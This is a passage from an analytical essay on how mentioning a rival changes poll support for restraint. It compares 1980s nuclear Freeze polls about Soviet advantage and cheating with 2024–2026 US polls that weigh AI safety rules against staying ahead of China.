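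Jim Bell, a consultant to Gallup who analyzed the results for the association, thought people had treated the freeze as a hypothetical. He summed up the evangelical view as "that would be wonderful; but realistically it can't be expected." Christianity Today likewise suggested that support might express only what people would like under ideal circumstances.

Bell's account of what people expected is convincing, but it doesn't follow that their support was weak. If the agreement depends on inspection and the Soviets refuse it, there is no agreement and the United States carries on as before. The earlier model of the choice can include this. Let *r* be the chance that the rival refuses to sign, and let *q* now be the chance that it complies if it does sign. The expected value of offering a freeze is then

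(1 − *r*)[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*].

The offer is a good one if the part in square brackets is positive. A high *r* brings the total closer to zero but never changes its sign. For someone with a *G* of 10, an *L* of 30 and 80 percent confidence in Soviet compliance, a signed agreement is worth 2. If that person also sees a 90 percent chance that the Soviets will refuse, the offer is still worth 0.2, so it makes sense to favor the freeze while expecting a refusal.

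This leaves out some drawbacks. A government might delay its own weapons programs while it waits for an answer, or a failed negotiation might make later ones harder. A person could also favor the freeze only because it seemed impossible, then lose enthusiasm if the Soviets agreed. Gallup's questions don't test for that. They also don't cover the harder case in which the Soviets sign but allow no inspectors, and Americans have to decide whether satellite monitoring is good enough.

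Besides inspection, some respondents worried about American nuclear inferiority. When Gallup asked which posed the greater risk of war, only 19 percent of evangelicals chose the continuing build-up by both sides, and more than half chose American inferiority. Among other respondents, 31 percent chose the build-up. Bell considered this question more revealing than the freeze question and took the answers as solid support for Reagan's policy of "peace through strength." But far more people favored the freeze than named the build-up as the greater risk, even outside the evangelical group. Many who did not see the build-up as the main risk of war were still willing to stop it, at least on terms they thought fair.

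In an April 1986 Gallup poll, 56 percent of Americans said that the United States should go along with a Soviet halt to nuclear testing, and 35 percent disagreed. The majority supported the halt even though Reagan maintained that American testing was vital to national security. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reports that 47 percent thought a loss of American nuclear strength was the greater war risk, while 39 percent thought the arms race was. The first group was more reluctant to support the halt, which fits the CBS/Times result. A test ban is narrower than a freeze, and the Soviets had already stopped testing, so the 56 percent doesn't show how much support the Freeze would have had.

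### Advantage compared with cheating

The Monitor gave no figure for a freeze on which the Soviets could cheat without detection, so there is no cheating result to compare with the 30 percent. Gallup's inspection question can't fill that gap because Gallup asked what people thought the Soviets would agree to, not whether supporters would give up the freeze if inspectors stayed out.

There is reason to expect a cheating condition to reduce support at least as much as an advantage condition. If the Soviets cheated successfully, they would gain a hidden advantage that the American government could not respond to. A respondent who dislikes a freeze that leaves the Soviets ahead should usually also dislike one that lets them get ahead in secret. But someone who objects to cheating might still accept a known and stable Soviet lead.

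For the 80-percent-confident person in the earlier model, an advantage that halves *G* does exactly as much damage as a ten-point fall in confidence. Someone who was relying on verification to keep the Soviets honest would probably lose far more than ten points if told that verification would fail. But someone who thinks a few hidden warheads are unimportant would have a much smaller *L*.

It would also matter whether a poll question said the Soviets "could cheat" or "would cheat." A respondent who thinks the Soviets want a freeze for their own economic reasons may believe that they could cheat but wouldn't bother. Wording that either side could cheat is formally even-handed, but few Americans were likely to picture their own government hiding warheads.

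The two conditions also call for different replies from a campaign for mutual restraint. Better inspection could satisfy someone who fears cheating, but not someone who thinks the Soviets are ahead, because even perfect inspection would only confirm that both sides were staying where they were. Burt made this distinction in the U.S. News interview, arguing that even a freeze the United States could verify "would perpetuate an unstable nuclear situation."

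### The Heritage Foundation's reading

On November 3, 1982, the day after voters in several states approved freeze measures, the Heritage Foundation argued in a paper that those victories meant less than they seemed to. Heritage said that surveys from the previous two decades showed consistent public opposition to nuclear agreements that would leave the United States in "relative inferiority" or that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. Because a ballot measure let voters choose only for or against, Heritage argued, many had used it to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons.

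The drop from 72 percent to 30 in the CBS/Times poll is good evidence for Heritage's claim about inferiority. The polls are weaker evidence for its claim about self-policing. People told Gallup that they did not expect the Soviets to accept inspection, which suggests distrust, but that doesn't mean they rejected an agreement. Heritage cited no survey where it made either claim, so readers could not check the "two decades."

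Heritage also had a reasonable point about ballots, since a simple question can attract people who disagree about what should come next. The National Academies similarly list the proposal's "simple, direct language" among the reasons for its rapid growth, along with anxiety about US-Soviet relations and the administration's early statements about fighting a nuclear war. But the question with the Soviet advantage was just as blunt, because it didn't let people say how large an advantage they would tolerate or what they would want in return. The 30 percent result may therefore partly reflect a dislike of losing to the Soviet Union, just as the 72 percent result may partly reflect a hope.

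The larger weakness is in how Heritage got from the poll to the conclusion that Americans really opposed the Freeze. That conclusion requires both that the public reject a freeze favoring the Soviets and that the proposed Freeze be one of those. The poll supports the first claim but provides no evidence for the second, which Heritage argued separately. The Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982), published in July, treated Soviet strategic advantages as an established fact, and its November paper repeated that the Soviets had "a definite margin of superiority." Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger went further, saying that a freeze at that point would invite a nuclear attack. But the Defense Department's own annual report had called the strategic forces roughly equal. For anyone who accepted that description, the 30 percent figure measured opinion about a different freeze from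 the one proposed.

Heritage also blamed the referendum results partly on a lack of organizations making the case against the Freeze. This suggests that support should have fallen as people heard the argument about Soviet superiority. But the president had been making that argument on national television since March 1982, and support for a freeze still averaged 72 percent in the 1983 polls. Most people had either not absorbed the argument or not accepted that it applied.

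In *Public mood*, a 1984 article in Foreign Affairs, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble were more optimistic than Heritage and concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms-control agreements. They found that Americans no longer believed the country could win or survive a nuclear war, and that opinions of the Soviet Union had become a mixture of positive and negative. This is compatible with much of what Heritage said about the polls, because a person can want a far-reaching agreement and still refuse one that leaves the other side stronger. Heritage doubted that the Freeze could be a fair agreement.

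### Whether the conditions described the Freeze

Supporters replied that the conditions described a different proposal, because the campaign had asked for a mutual freeze that both sides could verify. Pro-freeze commercials also promised strict safeguards against cheating and addressed viewers' distrust of the Russians. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report showed some of these commercials in *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, broadcast in the week before the 1982 elections.

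Most of the written proposals support what the freeze's supporters said about cheating, because a freeze on which either country could cheat undetected would not meet their terms. The Heritage Foundation reprinted several of the proposals in its paper. California's measure called for a halt that both sides could check and verify, and New Jersey's for a "mutual, verifiable halt." The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution said that the two countries should "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze." A House resolution by Clement Zablocki and Jonathan Bingham added that the United States should approve the SALT II arms treaty only if it kept adequate means of verification. The title of Michigan's measure, "Mutual Nuclear Weapons Freeze," does not mention verification.

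A voter who supported a verifiable freeze and rejected an unverifiable one would have been consistent, and would have agreed with the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution on both points. A poll that found this pattern would show that people took the word "verifiable" seriously, not that their support was shallow.

The resolution's call for verification didn't guarantee that the United States could obtain a verifiable freeze, and Kennedy and Hatfield had left the "when and how" to the negotiators. Burt doubted that the Soviets would accept the necessary inspections, while Hatfield trusted satellites and other intelligence to catch violations. If Burt was right, negotiators would eventually have had to choose between no freeze and one with imperfect checks, so a pollster who asked about some risk of cheating would have been asking about a decision the country might face. Asking about cheating that nobody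 could detect went beyond that decision, because satellites could see deployments and full missile tests.

The supporters' reply is weaker for questions about Soviet advantage. "Mutual" in the freeze proposals means that both sides stop, and none of the proposals required the two sides to be equal when they stopped. The Zablocki-Bingham resolution does use the word "equitable," but for the reductions that would follow a freeze. Senators Jackson and Warner wrote equality into their competing resolution. If the Soviets were ahead in 1982, the Freeze as written would have kept them ahead until later negotiations changed it. A pollster who asked about a Soviet advantage therefore did not contradict the text of the proposal, though one who asked about undetectable cheating would have.

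Supporters had to rely on facts about the arsenals instead. The Texas Observer reported that the freeze campaign answered Reagan by saying that the two sides were at overall parity and neither would gain. Hatfield put the totals at more than 9,000 American warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones, and said the American ones were far more accurate. But he counted 2,000 Soviet missiles in Europe and 1,200 American ones, including those on submarines, so by his figures the Soviets led in missiles there even though the overall balance favored the United States. Burt conceded that there were many ways to measure the balance, but said the Soviets were ahead by most of them.

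Whether the Soviets had an "advantage in nuclear strength" therefore depended on what a respondent counted. People who opposed a freeze on that condition may have objected to any Soviet lead, or only to one large enough to matter in a war. Freeze supporters could fairly criticize the poll for leaving this unclear, but the condition was still relevant to their proposal, since a freeze at present levels preserves whatever differences exist.

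People who stopped supporting the freeze when the question assumed a Soviet lead could have supported the Jackson-Warner plan instead. The Congressional Research Service cited a Gallup poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans favored cutting both countries' arsenals in half. This suggests that many who would not accept a Soviet lead still wanted fewer weapons on both sides. The 42-point drop measures only lost support for a freeze under that assumption, and some of those people probably preferred another form of restraint to an arms race.

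### The dispute over SALT II

Conservatives were already complaining about the wording of arms-control polls before the Freeze existed. In *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, written while the two governments were still negotiating the treaty they signed in June 1979, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly objected to a survey by the pollster Louis Harris. Harris had reported that Americans favored a new strategic arms agreement by 75 percent to 12. Schlafly thought his description of the agreement had produced that result. Harris had told people that it would limit the number of warheads and missiles each country could deploy, but not that it would leave their size and power unrestricted. Schlafly wrote that Soviet missiles would therefore be able to carry up to six times the weight of American ones.

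Schlafly's argument is an early form of the advantage condition. She wanted pollsters to include a fact that made the treaty look favorable to the Soviets, and she expected support to fall when they did. Her complaint about omission has some merit, because numerical limits are the most reassuring part of such an agreement, and a person who hears only about them may assume that it also makes the two forces equal. But missile size is only one measure of those forces, as Hatfield's figures on warheads and accuracy later showed. A pollster who mentioned the heavier Soviet missiles but not the more accurate American ones would have biased the question in the other direction.

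Schlafly had a similar objection to the word "détente," the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Harris found 71 percent in favor and 15 percent against after describing it as the two countries "seeking out areas of agreement and cooperation." Schlafly called this a "pollyanna definition" and was surprised that support was not higher. Schlafly proposed telling people that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev considered détente a way to create better conditions for building communism. Brezhnev had said so in 1976, but including it would have replaced a description by détente's supporters with one its opponents liked to quote, and neither would have told people much about the actual policy.

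The suggested rewording on nuclear tests shows how much an added condition can change a question. Harris had found that 74 percent of Americans favored a US-Soviet agreement to end all nuclear testing and 17 percent opposed it. Schlafly proposed asking instead whether people favored an agreement that would stop American tests "but permit the Soviets to continue testing their nuclear weapons." Schlafly justified this wording by noting that the Soviets had ended an earlier testing moratorium in 1961 with a large series of explosions after, in Schlafly's account, a year of secret preparation.

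That history would have been a legitimate counterargument, and a pollster could have told respondents about it and then asked about the same agreement. Schlafly's version describes an agreement that lets the Soviets test, which nobody was proposing. It turns a prediction that they would break the rules into one of the rules. Hardly anyone would say yes to that, even among people who thought a real test ban was worth the risk. Schlafly later described the Freeze in a similar way. Her *Fallacies of the Freeze People* stressed a suggestion by freeze advocates that either country might start with "unilateral" steps to show good faith, but the measures voters saw in California and New Jersey called for both countries to stop.

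People who worked with polls knew that results were sensitive to wording. In *Pollsters and Polling*, from the late 1970s, David Gergen, then managing editor of Public Opinion magazine, warned that even slight differences could dramatically affect the outcome. Schlafly wanted a larger change, from Harris's question, which left out reasons to doubt that the Soviets would keep an agreement, to one that left out the possibility that they might.

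## What the public already believed about the rival

People learn something from a clause about a rival only if they did not already believe it. Someone who supports a freeze while sure that the Soviets cheat on treaties has presumably already taken cheating into account, so mentioning it should not change that person's answer much. It should have more effect on someone who had assumed that the Soviets would comply.

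In the earlier model, someone who puts *G*, the gain from mutual restraint, at 10 and gives the Soviets only a one-in-five chance of complying will favor a freeze only if *L*, the loss if the United States alone holds back, is below 2.5. If that person puts the chance at four in five, *L* can be almost 40. Distrustful supporters therefore think that cheating would do little harm, so they lose little when a pollster tells them to expect it, while trusting supporters may lose much more.

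This assumes that people use their beliefs when they answer. A person might think the Soviets are ahead but not connect that with the freeze until an interviewer does. Polls from the 1980s give some idea of how often that happened.

### Soviet strength, aims and honesty

When President Reagan said in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had a margin of superiority, much of the public already thought so. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, Tom W. Smith's 1983 review of polls, reports that the share who thought the United States was behind in nuclear arms rose from 28 percent in November 1977 to 41 percent in April 1982. CBS and the Times found in May 1982, the same month they asked their freeze questions, that 47 percent thought the United States was weaker than the Soviet Union in nuclear strength, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and only 9 percent thought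 the United States was superior.

Many people also disliked this situation. In February 1981, 52 percent said American military strength should be superior to the Soviet Union's, and 39 percent said it should be about equal.

Views of Soviet aims were even more negative. In September 1981, 69 percent told Roper that the Soviet Union sought global domination, and about half of those thought it would risk a major war to get it. The share who expected the Soviets to risk a major war had jumped from 18 percent in the fall of 1979 to 39 percent the following February, after the invasion of Afghanistan.

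Most Americans did not trust the Soviets to keep their word. NBC and the Associated Press asked four times in 1978 and 1979 whether the Russians could be trusted to live up to agreements that would relax tensions, and between 64 and 71 percent said no each time. *Nuclear Deposturing and U.S. Public Opinion* (Hinote 1994) collects later polls that show the same distrust. In July 1982, 83 percent did not believe the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In November 1985, 79 percent told ABC and the Washington Post that the Soviets would try to cheat on a nuclear arms agreement.

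Public opinion on Soviet military strength was less settled. In a survey Gallup conducted for the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations in the fall of 1982, a plurality thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal militarily, a more optimistic result than the CBS/Times poll found in May. The results may differ partly because the council asked about military power in general, and partly because of Reagan's military spending, which the council credited with making people feel more secure. When respondents rated how warmly they felt toward 24 countries, the Soviet Union still came last.

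### Distrust and support in the same people

Three-quarters of the public in the Chicago survey nevertheless favored arms-control agreements with the Soviets. In August 1978, 71 percent told NBC and the Associated Press that they favored a new agreement to limit nuclear weapons, while 69 percent said the Russians could not be trusted to keep agreements. At least 40 percent must have held both views.

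In April 1979, Louis Harris asked people whether they agreed that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting nuclear weapons, because Americans would probably keep their end of the bargain and the Russians would not. Forty-two percent agreed and 51 percent disagreed. A month earlier, 64 percent had told NBC and the Associated Press that the Russians could not be trusted. So many people seem to have accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. They may have thought that the United States would catch any cheating, or that a treaty the Soviets partly kept was better than none. Harris's statement combines a prediction with a recommendation, so the results don't show which one respondents rejected.

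Distrust hurt support for an actual treaty more than support for arms limits in general. In October 1980, 70 percent favored agreements to limit nuclear weapons, but a month later only 26 percent told Roper that the Senate should vote for SALT II, and 36 percent said it should vote against. Smith thought that publicity about Senate opposition and a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba had turned a plurality against the treaty. He expected the Freeze to follow the same pattern, with strong support for the principle but "major requirements that the reductions be equitable and verifiable."

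Gallup came closest to testing that directly in November 1982, when it asked whether people favored an "immediate, verifiable freeze." Hinote breaks down the answers by what respondents believed about the Soviets.

| What the respondent believed | Favor a freeze | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% | 20% |
| Soviet compliance could be verified | 85% | 11% |
| Soviet compliance could not be verified | 65% | 30% |
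| The two countries were about equal in nuclear arms | 81% | 13% |
| The Soviet Union was stronger | 68% | 29% |
| The United States was stronger | 68% | 24% |

Nearly two-thirds of people who thought a freeze could not be verified still favored one. Support was 20 points higher among those who thought it could be verified, so the belief mattered, but it did not decide the issue for most people. Believing that the Soviets were stronger mattered less. Support among people who believed this was 13 points lower than among those who thought the two countries were equal, and exactly the same as among those who thought the United States was stronger.

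The 13-point gap is also far smaller than the 42-point drop in support when the CBS/Times question stipulated a Soviet advantage. The belief's true effect may be even smaller, because people who thought the Soviets were stronger probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as having a generally tougher view of foreign policy.

A rough calculation suggests that some people who already thought the Soviets were ahead changed their answer when the question mentioned a Soviet advantage. If 47 percent of the public thought the Soviets were ahead, and 68 percent of them favored a freeze, then about 32 percent of the public held both views. If all of them had already taken the Soviet lead into account, they should still have favored a freeze when the question mentioned it. But only 30 percent of the whole sample did, and that must include some people who, like Senator Hatfield, did not think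 the Soviets were ahead overall. The two polls were six months apart and came from different firms, so the figures are approximate, but they would have to be quite inaccurate to reverse the conclusion.

Some of them had probably never connected the nuclear balance with the freeze. Others may have thought the question was about a new or larger advantage that the freeze itself would create.

The first explanation depends on how much a reminder can change people's opinions. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, including many of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. The film made people think about nuclear war more and made their expectations bleaker, but studies repeatedly found no effect on their views of arms control or defense spending. Fiske's explanation was that a reminder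 strengthens whatever response a person was already inclined to make. If so, it would be surprising for a reminder of a Soviet lead to change so many people's minds. But the film made no argument about policy, whereas the CBS/Times clause described a consequence of the policy people were judging, so I would expect the clause to have more effect.

### Which beliefs separated supporters from opponents

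Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze at 77 percent, with few differences by gender, age, income or education. Supporters and opponents differed more in their beliefs about the Soviet Union. Feshbach and White (1986), in *Individual Differences in Attitudes Towards Nuclear Arms Policies*, surveyed residents of Muncie, Indiana, and found that the two sides differed in their fear and distrust of the Soviet Union and in their willingness to call freeze supporters stupid and unpatriotic. Opponents were also more likely to think a freeze would be useless because the Soviets would cheat.

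This fits the Gallup result on verification. It also means that the most distrustful people were often not among the Freeze's supporters even before a pollster mentioned cheating. Its supporters would therefore be more trusting than the public as a whole, or less worried about the consequences of cheating. Feshbach and White's study covers only one town, and the direction of influence is uncertain. People who disliked the peace movement for other reasons may have come to stress Soviet cheating because it was a good argument against the Freeze.

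Feshbach and White thought that dwelling on the horrors of nuclear war would persuade few people, and the evidence on *The Day After* supports this. They advised campaigners to explain how arms control could improve national security. That advice is plausible, since opponents objected mainly on security grounds, but the correlations don't show that following it would have changed anyone's mind.

### Arms control after the threat receded

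If distrust had been holding down support for arms control, support should have risen as the Cold War ended, because trust rose. In January 1985, 24 percent of respondents in a CBS and New York Times poll said the Soviet Union would live up to a new agreement limiting nuclear weapons, and 59 percent said it would not. By October 1991, 50 percent thought it would and 35 percent thought it would not.

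Support for arms control changed much less. In the polls that Hinote collected, 72 percent in 1981 favored a US-Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons, 78 percent in 1984 favored a freeze, and 76 percent approved of the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. In 1991, 71 percent approved of arms reductions that President George H. W. Bush had just announced. The polls asked about different policies, so small differences between them mean little, but they show no sign of a rise to match the doubling of trust.

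One reason is that support was already high, and the people still opposed may have had objections that friendlier Soviet behavior did not resolve. Another is that most people's support for an agreement had never depended on trusting the Soviets. Greater trust might instead have reduced opposition when a question mentioned Soviet cheating or advantage. Repeating the 1982 question about advantage would have been the natural way to test this, but Hinote lists no repeat.

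In another 1991 poll, 64 percent of the public still agreed that "you cannot really trust the Russians," compared with 25 percent of senior people with knowledge of international affairs. Hinote, writing for the US military command responsible for nuclear forces, warned that politicians could lose support if they seemed to let the country's guard down without making sure that Russia did the same. He acknowledged that he was inferring this from general attitudes, since none of the polls had asked about the measures he was assessing.

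### Who Americans think is ahead in AI

Well before chatbots became popular, Americans doubted that their country led in AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment that randomly assigned people to rate AI research in either the United States or China, compared with other industrialized countries. Each person rated only one country, so nobody had to think about a race between them. Ten percent called American research the best in the world and another 36 percent called it above average, for a total of 46 percent. For China the figures were 7 and 45 percent, for a slightly higher total of 52 percent.

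In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether China or the United States was more advanced in AI. Three times as many said China as said the United States, and a third were not sure.

| | China more advanced | US more advanced | About equal | Not sure | US leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% | 43% |
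| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% | 34% |

President Trump and David Sacks both argue from the premise that the United States is ahead of China, which only about one American in eight believes. Their argument could still persuade people who think China is ahead, because they may want the United States to catch up. For those people, though, the argument is closer to Reagan's, which was about a rival that already led.

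A poll by the London consultancy Public First found almost the reverse among Americans. According to Futurism, 51 percent said that the United States was leading, 24 percent said China, and 25 percent did not know. Those figures add up to 100 percent, so they include no one who answered that the two were equal, an option that Pew offered. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who told Pew "about equal" had chosen the United States instead, its total would have been 30 percent, and Pew's figure for China would still have been 12 points higher than Public First's. "Leading" in capability and innovation may also suggest something different from "more advanced," perhaps successful companies as well as good technology. Many Americans probably have no firm view and answer according to how they interpret the question. Pew's large "not sure" group also suggests this.

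Elsewhere, more people thought China was ahead. Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries, and China came first in 11 of them, all but the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* calls these results clear majorities, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports at least 40 percent in Canada, Britain and France, so some may have been pluralities. People were less likely to trust China's AI than to think it was ahead, the same mix of respect and suspicion found in Cold War polls.

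### How much the lead matters

People who believe that China is ahead in AI, or soon will be, may not be very concerned about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6.

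RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a competition the country must win. In Pew's survey, only 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important, but another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Together they make 77 percent, close to RAND's 72. The two surveys differ mainly in how they classify people in the middle. Neither measured what respondents would give up for the lead, so people who rated it highly could also want strict safety rules.

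RAND also tried to separate rivalry with China from interest in the technology. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those who rated themselves more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars cared more about American leadership, but were not noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the desire for an American lead comes largely from the opportunities people see in AI, while concern about China reflects a broader rivalry.

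The second half of that conclusion is persuasive, since a fear specific to AI ought to vary with how well people know it. The first half is less certain, because people who say they are familiar with AI may follow the news more, including news about an AI race. If RAND is right, though, the choice between "the United States would lose its lead" and "China would take the lead" matters more than it seems to. The two clauses describe nearly the same event, but the first appeals to enthusiasm for the technology and the second to feelings about China.

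Republicans and Democrats differ sharply on how much harm falling behind China would do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that most Republicans thought their lives would get worse if China surpassed the United States in power and influence, while most Democrats thought theirs would not. In the model, *L* is therefore larger for Republicans. Republicans are also less likely than Democrats to think that China has already overtaken the United States in AI, so a clause about China getting ahead would give more of them something new to consider. Both differences suggest that such a clause should reduce support for restraint more among Republicans. Age should matter too, because 56 percent of people 65 and over told Pew that US leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

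### Trust in China and support for military AI

Distrust of a rival need not affect opinion about a technology, even a military one. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

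Trust in China did not predict support for military AI in any of the nine countries. People who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive in four countries (Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland), probably because of the war in Ukraine. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States were also more supportive.

These effects were small. On the survey's seven-point scales, going from the lowest to the highest trust in Russia was associated with a drop in support of about 0.3 points in each of Italy, Spain and Finland. Going from the least to the most optimistic view of AI's benefits for society was associated with a rise of about 2.7 points across the nine countries. General willingness to use military force was also more strongly associated with support than trust was.

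People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. These respondents may have reasoned that if a technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it. Or they may just have thought AI was important, for good and ill. The survey could not distinguish the two explanations.

A person can support military AI and also want strict rules for companies, and trusting China to behave responsibly is different from believing that it is ahead. But the result does suggest that Americans who distrust China don't automatically apply that distrust to a question about AI. None of the six descriptions mentioned China. A rival clause explicitly links China to AI, so it could change answers even among people who have distrusted China for years.

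### Reading a change in answers

Existing beliefs also affect how people interpret a rival clause. "Even if China gets ahead" implies that China is now behind. The 36 percent of Americans who think China is more advanced may read the clause as a mistake, as good news about the present, or as a warning that the gap will grow. "Staying ahead of China" poses a similar problem for them. A pollster could avoid it by asking about a pause that left China "further ahead than it would otherwise be," which makes sense whichever country a person believes is ahead now.

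The size of a drop in support does not show whether a clause told people something new or reminded them of what they already believed. Suppose 40 percent of a sample already think China will soon lead, and a clause saying so lowers overall support for a pause by 20 points. If the clause affected only people who did not already think this, support among that 60 percent must have fallen by about 33 points. If support fell by 20 points in both groups, the clause did something other than supply information. It may have made people think about a prospect they had been ignoring, or led them to blame the pause for China's lead.

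A pollster can distinguish these cases by measuring what people already believe about the rival and comparing how far support drops in each group. Asking about China's progress just before the baseline question would remind everyone of the rival, and asking after the clause would pick up beliefs that the clause had already changed. A separate interview some days earlier avoids both problems, but the pollster then has to reach the same people twice.

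If mentioning the rival doesn't change support, the result is just as ambiguous. People may not care whether China leads, or they may care a great deal and have already taken it into account when answering the baseline question. In the second case, support for restraint would be higher if there were no rival to worry about.

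## AI polls that set restraint against staying ahead of China

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, and most also want rules that could slow its development. Gallup asked about both in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent of adults thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, so at least 59 percent held both views.

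Other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution on AI and staying ahead of China. Their results range from a four-to-one preference for caution to an even split.

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) interviewed 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) gives the results of a similar Fox question from May 2026 that did not mention a rival.

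In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked voters about stricter AI rules in a question that mentioned losing the lead to China. A majority still chose stricter rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The Politico Poll found a much closer division that September. According to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 percent of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk.

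Groups with a position on AI policy have run similar polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favors "a more cautious path" in AI development, gave the results of a June 2024 survey to TIME. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about limits on AI before and after raising the threat from China. Its survey is undated but probably from 2023 or soon after, because the project describes a 2022 White House document as a possible basis for future laws. Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for TechNet, a network of technology executives. The poll included China in an argument against letting each state write its own AI rules.

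| Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project | Undated, probably about 2023 | Policies that limit rapid AI development, or policies that allow it | 66% to 19% for limits at first; 50% to 33% after questions about China | America's New Majority Project |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 people | "Taking a careful controlled approach," or moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | Careful approach: 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans | TIME |
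| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Use the US advantage to prevent any country from building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% for prevention | TIME |
| Change Research | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules (no rival named) | 80% to 9% for rules | Vigers and Lall |
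| TechNet, by Morning Consult | November 2025, 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence," or 50 separate state policies | 71% to 29% for one policy at first; 75% to 25% after arguments that named China | TechNet |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care | Balara |
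| Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if that potentially cedes the lead in AI to China | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Regulation that protects the public interest, or regulation that promotes innovation (no rival named) | 80% to 19% for protection | Balara |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Focus more on AI safety review," or "focus more on AI opportunity," after a mention of foreign competitors | 69% to 19% for review | AI Policy Institute |
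| Politico | September 2026, Americans | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk from AI | Split | Goddard |

Quotation marks enclose the pollsters' own words, and the other entries condense the questions.

Some of the differences between the polls come from how many people avoided choosing. Almost everyone in the Fox polls picked a side, but 27 percent of the 2024 AI Policy Institute sample chose neither preventing powerful AI nor racing China to it. Among people who picked a side, the share for restraint was 90 percent in the Gallup survey, about 80 percent in both Fox polls, 78 percent in the institute's 2026 survey and 68 percent in its 2024 question about China. In the America's New Majority Project poll, it was 78 percent before the questions about China and 60 percent after. The polls rank in about the same order as when undecided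 people are included, so undecided people do not explain most of the variation.

### Careful development and slower development

Almost anyone can support a "careful approach" to AI. In Fox's poll, the phrase could mean a week of extra testing or a pause of several years, and respondents did not have to say which. The alternative, rapid advancement, also sounds careless. Voters who wanted fast development with good testing had no suitable answer and may have picked "careful" as the safer option.

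Politico's respondents had to accept an actual slowdown. Gallup's question fell somewhere in between, because people accepted slower development as a consequence of keeping rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind. Keeping existing rules is also easier to support than adding new ones.

In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 survey, the same people answered two questions about an AI race, and their answers show how much the severity of a policy can matter. In the first, three-quarters of each party chose the careful option, which was to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. In the second, only half the sample chose a much more ambitious policy, under which the country would use its advantage to enforce "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" and so keep anyone from building a powerful AI system.

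Only the second question named China, which could partly explain its lower support. But only 23 percent chose to outpace China, fewer than the 27 percent who chose neither. Many people who hesitated to back a worldwide restriction were apparently not eager for a race either.

Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that the public wanted "some third way" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein. This is a fair reading of the institute's results, including those from 2026, when mandatory standards drew more support than either a ban or no regulation. It may also explain why the Politico result was so much closer, because people who favor a third way probably hope to have safety rules and keep the lead, while Politico's respondents had to judge a policy that might lose that lead.

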